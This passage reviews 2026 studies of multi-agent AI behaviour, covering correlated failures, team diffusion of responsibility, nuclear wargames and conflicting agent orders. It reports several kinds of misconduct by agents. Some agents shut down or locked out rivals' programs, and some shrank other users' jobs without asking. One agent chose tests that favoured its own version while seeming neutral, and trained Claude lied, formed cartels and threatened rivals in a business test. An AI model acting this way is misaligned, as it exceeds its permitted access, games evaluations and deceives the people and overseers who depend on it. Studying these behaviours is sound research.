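In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 usable programs, written in three programming languages by models from several developers, on a million random inputs each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

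Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received. Variety among the programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for common weaknesses among AI traders. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. In a large market, unrelated errors of this kind cancel out. If they are correlated, some error remains however many traders there are:

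variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. In their data σ² was about 0.021 and the last term about 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would therefore fall only to about 0.0101. With 100 independent traders it would fall to 0.0002.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and those pairs share models, so the result needs a larger test. If it holds up, rivals could not avoid sharing errors simply by building their own models.

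Ross and colleagues then filled a simulated market with copies of one model at a time. These traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did when they had accurate information. When they were given commentary describing the displayed value as 25 to 30 per cent too high, they often sold when they should have bought, and the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures obedience to instructions.

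Copies of one model can also wreck a shared resource even when no false information is involved. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competed for places in a job queue with limited capacity. They all decided to flood it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Two rival governments could likewise rely on AI advisers that share a flaw. If both advisers overrated their own side's chances, both governments might expect to win a war, and Fearon's bargaining range could disappear. None of these experiments placed agents with a shared flaw on opposing sides of a conflict.

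### Partners that don't do their part

People increasingly have their own agents, which must share things with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five models in 77 scenarios, comparing a single coordinator acting for every user with a team in which each agent acted for one user. The scores below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose members could exchange messages.

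| What the users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A team lead who ranked jobs by value, in teams of four and eight |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Telling every agent which jobs mattered most |
| A clinic's calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled successfully | 84.3% | Firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
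| A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's success rate | About twice the team's | Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages |

In the budget setting, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and the runs in which they did this usually scored higher.

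The clinic is the clearest case of a partner failing. When agents running GPT-5.6-terra could not message one another, some stopped replying, and the test software removed them after five empty replies in a row. At least 63 urgent patients called back and reached nobody, and none of them got an appointment in time. The failures harmed patients who depended on those agents, but this is not a case of one agent's failure causing another's.

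A partner can also fail by leaving a job to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them and sending everyone else home would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

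When a team of Mythos Preview agents, one manager and eight programmers, built programs, the share of cases those programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than for programs built by a single agent. On another task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was only about 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. So an agent's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

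Team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were more likely to leave a problem alone if they found it outside their own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, these lapses statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Another Claude model identified the lapses from the records, and it knew how each run had turned out, which may have biased its judgement.

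Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change anyone's work. Rival powers have no such lead, since the Great Kings had no higher court and no state today would let a neutral official rewrite its AI. In a more encouraging result from *Worse Together*, Opus 5 agents in the code queue did about as well without a lead, provided they all knew the order of priority. A treaty could set such an order, but the agents accepted theirs from a manager, while rivals would first have to agree on one.

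### Language models as rival states

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Each model reached or passed the level of battlefield nuclear use in most of its games.

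Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser but already extreme step, which a rule simulating accidents turned into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game, mostly by holding back, but won three quarters of the games with a deadline. This fits Fearon's argument that a side expecting a worse position later has reason to act now, although the deadline games also used different stories.

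Payne named a winner in every game, so the results can't show how often both sides would have been ruined. It is also risky to read much into the "personalities" Payne gives the models, such as "The Madman" for Gemini. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, most of which Payne didn't test, thousands of nuclear-policy questions, five times each. On questions about escalation, a model's five answers all matched only 43 per cent of the time. If a model often changes its answer to the same question, a handful of games won't reveal a stable character.

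In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), players choose only between attacking and waiting. A player does best by attacking someone who waits, second best when everyone waits, third best in a mutual attack, and worst by waiting while someone else attacks. Any attack ends the game. Four models played 320 games, each model only against copies of itself.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
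|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |

Chupilkin takes the three-player result as support for the view that multipolarity makes war more likely, though in Wilkinson's terms three powers are tripolar rather than multipolar. Much of the increase may come simply from having another player who could start a war. If each player independently held back 59 per cent of the time, war would break out in 65 per cent of two-player games and 79 per cent of three-player games, even if no player became more aggressive. But Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic two-player game and did so in 30 per cent of three-player games, so the extra player changed how at least one model behaved.

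Messages clearly helped two players, but Chupilkin did not test them with three. The game also leaves out most of what the Great Kings dealt with. Players cannot lose a province, recover, buy off an enemy or find an ally.

### Agents with incompatible orders

One of Anthropic's experiments came closer to a real conflict. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on the same machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they stopped one another's programs and locked one another out. One agent worried that an endless struggle would leave the system unusable for all of them.

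The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked the others out. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the eventual winner had looked for tests that would favour its own version while seeming neutral. The losers accepted the result and gave up their original instructions.

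The agents had conflicting goals, but they reached a peaceful bargain and kept it. However, they were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another. They also had nothing of their own to lose and could ask a human to step in, and each run lasted only four hours.

Training can change how agents treat competitors. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do well in business, it lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Those behaviours disappeared in a later model that Anthropic built without that training.

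None of these studies tests autonomous systems that keep resources for months or years, have conflicting aims and can be destroyed. Such systems might be more cautious than agents with nothing to lose, or they might attack sooner to protect what they had. To study mutual ruin, researchers would need an experiment in which every side could lose at once. They would also need to remove one power and see whether its rivals failed too, as Linkov and colleagues did in a model of the Bronze Age kingdoms.
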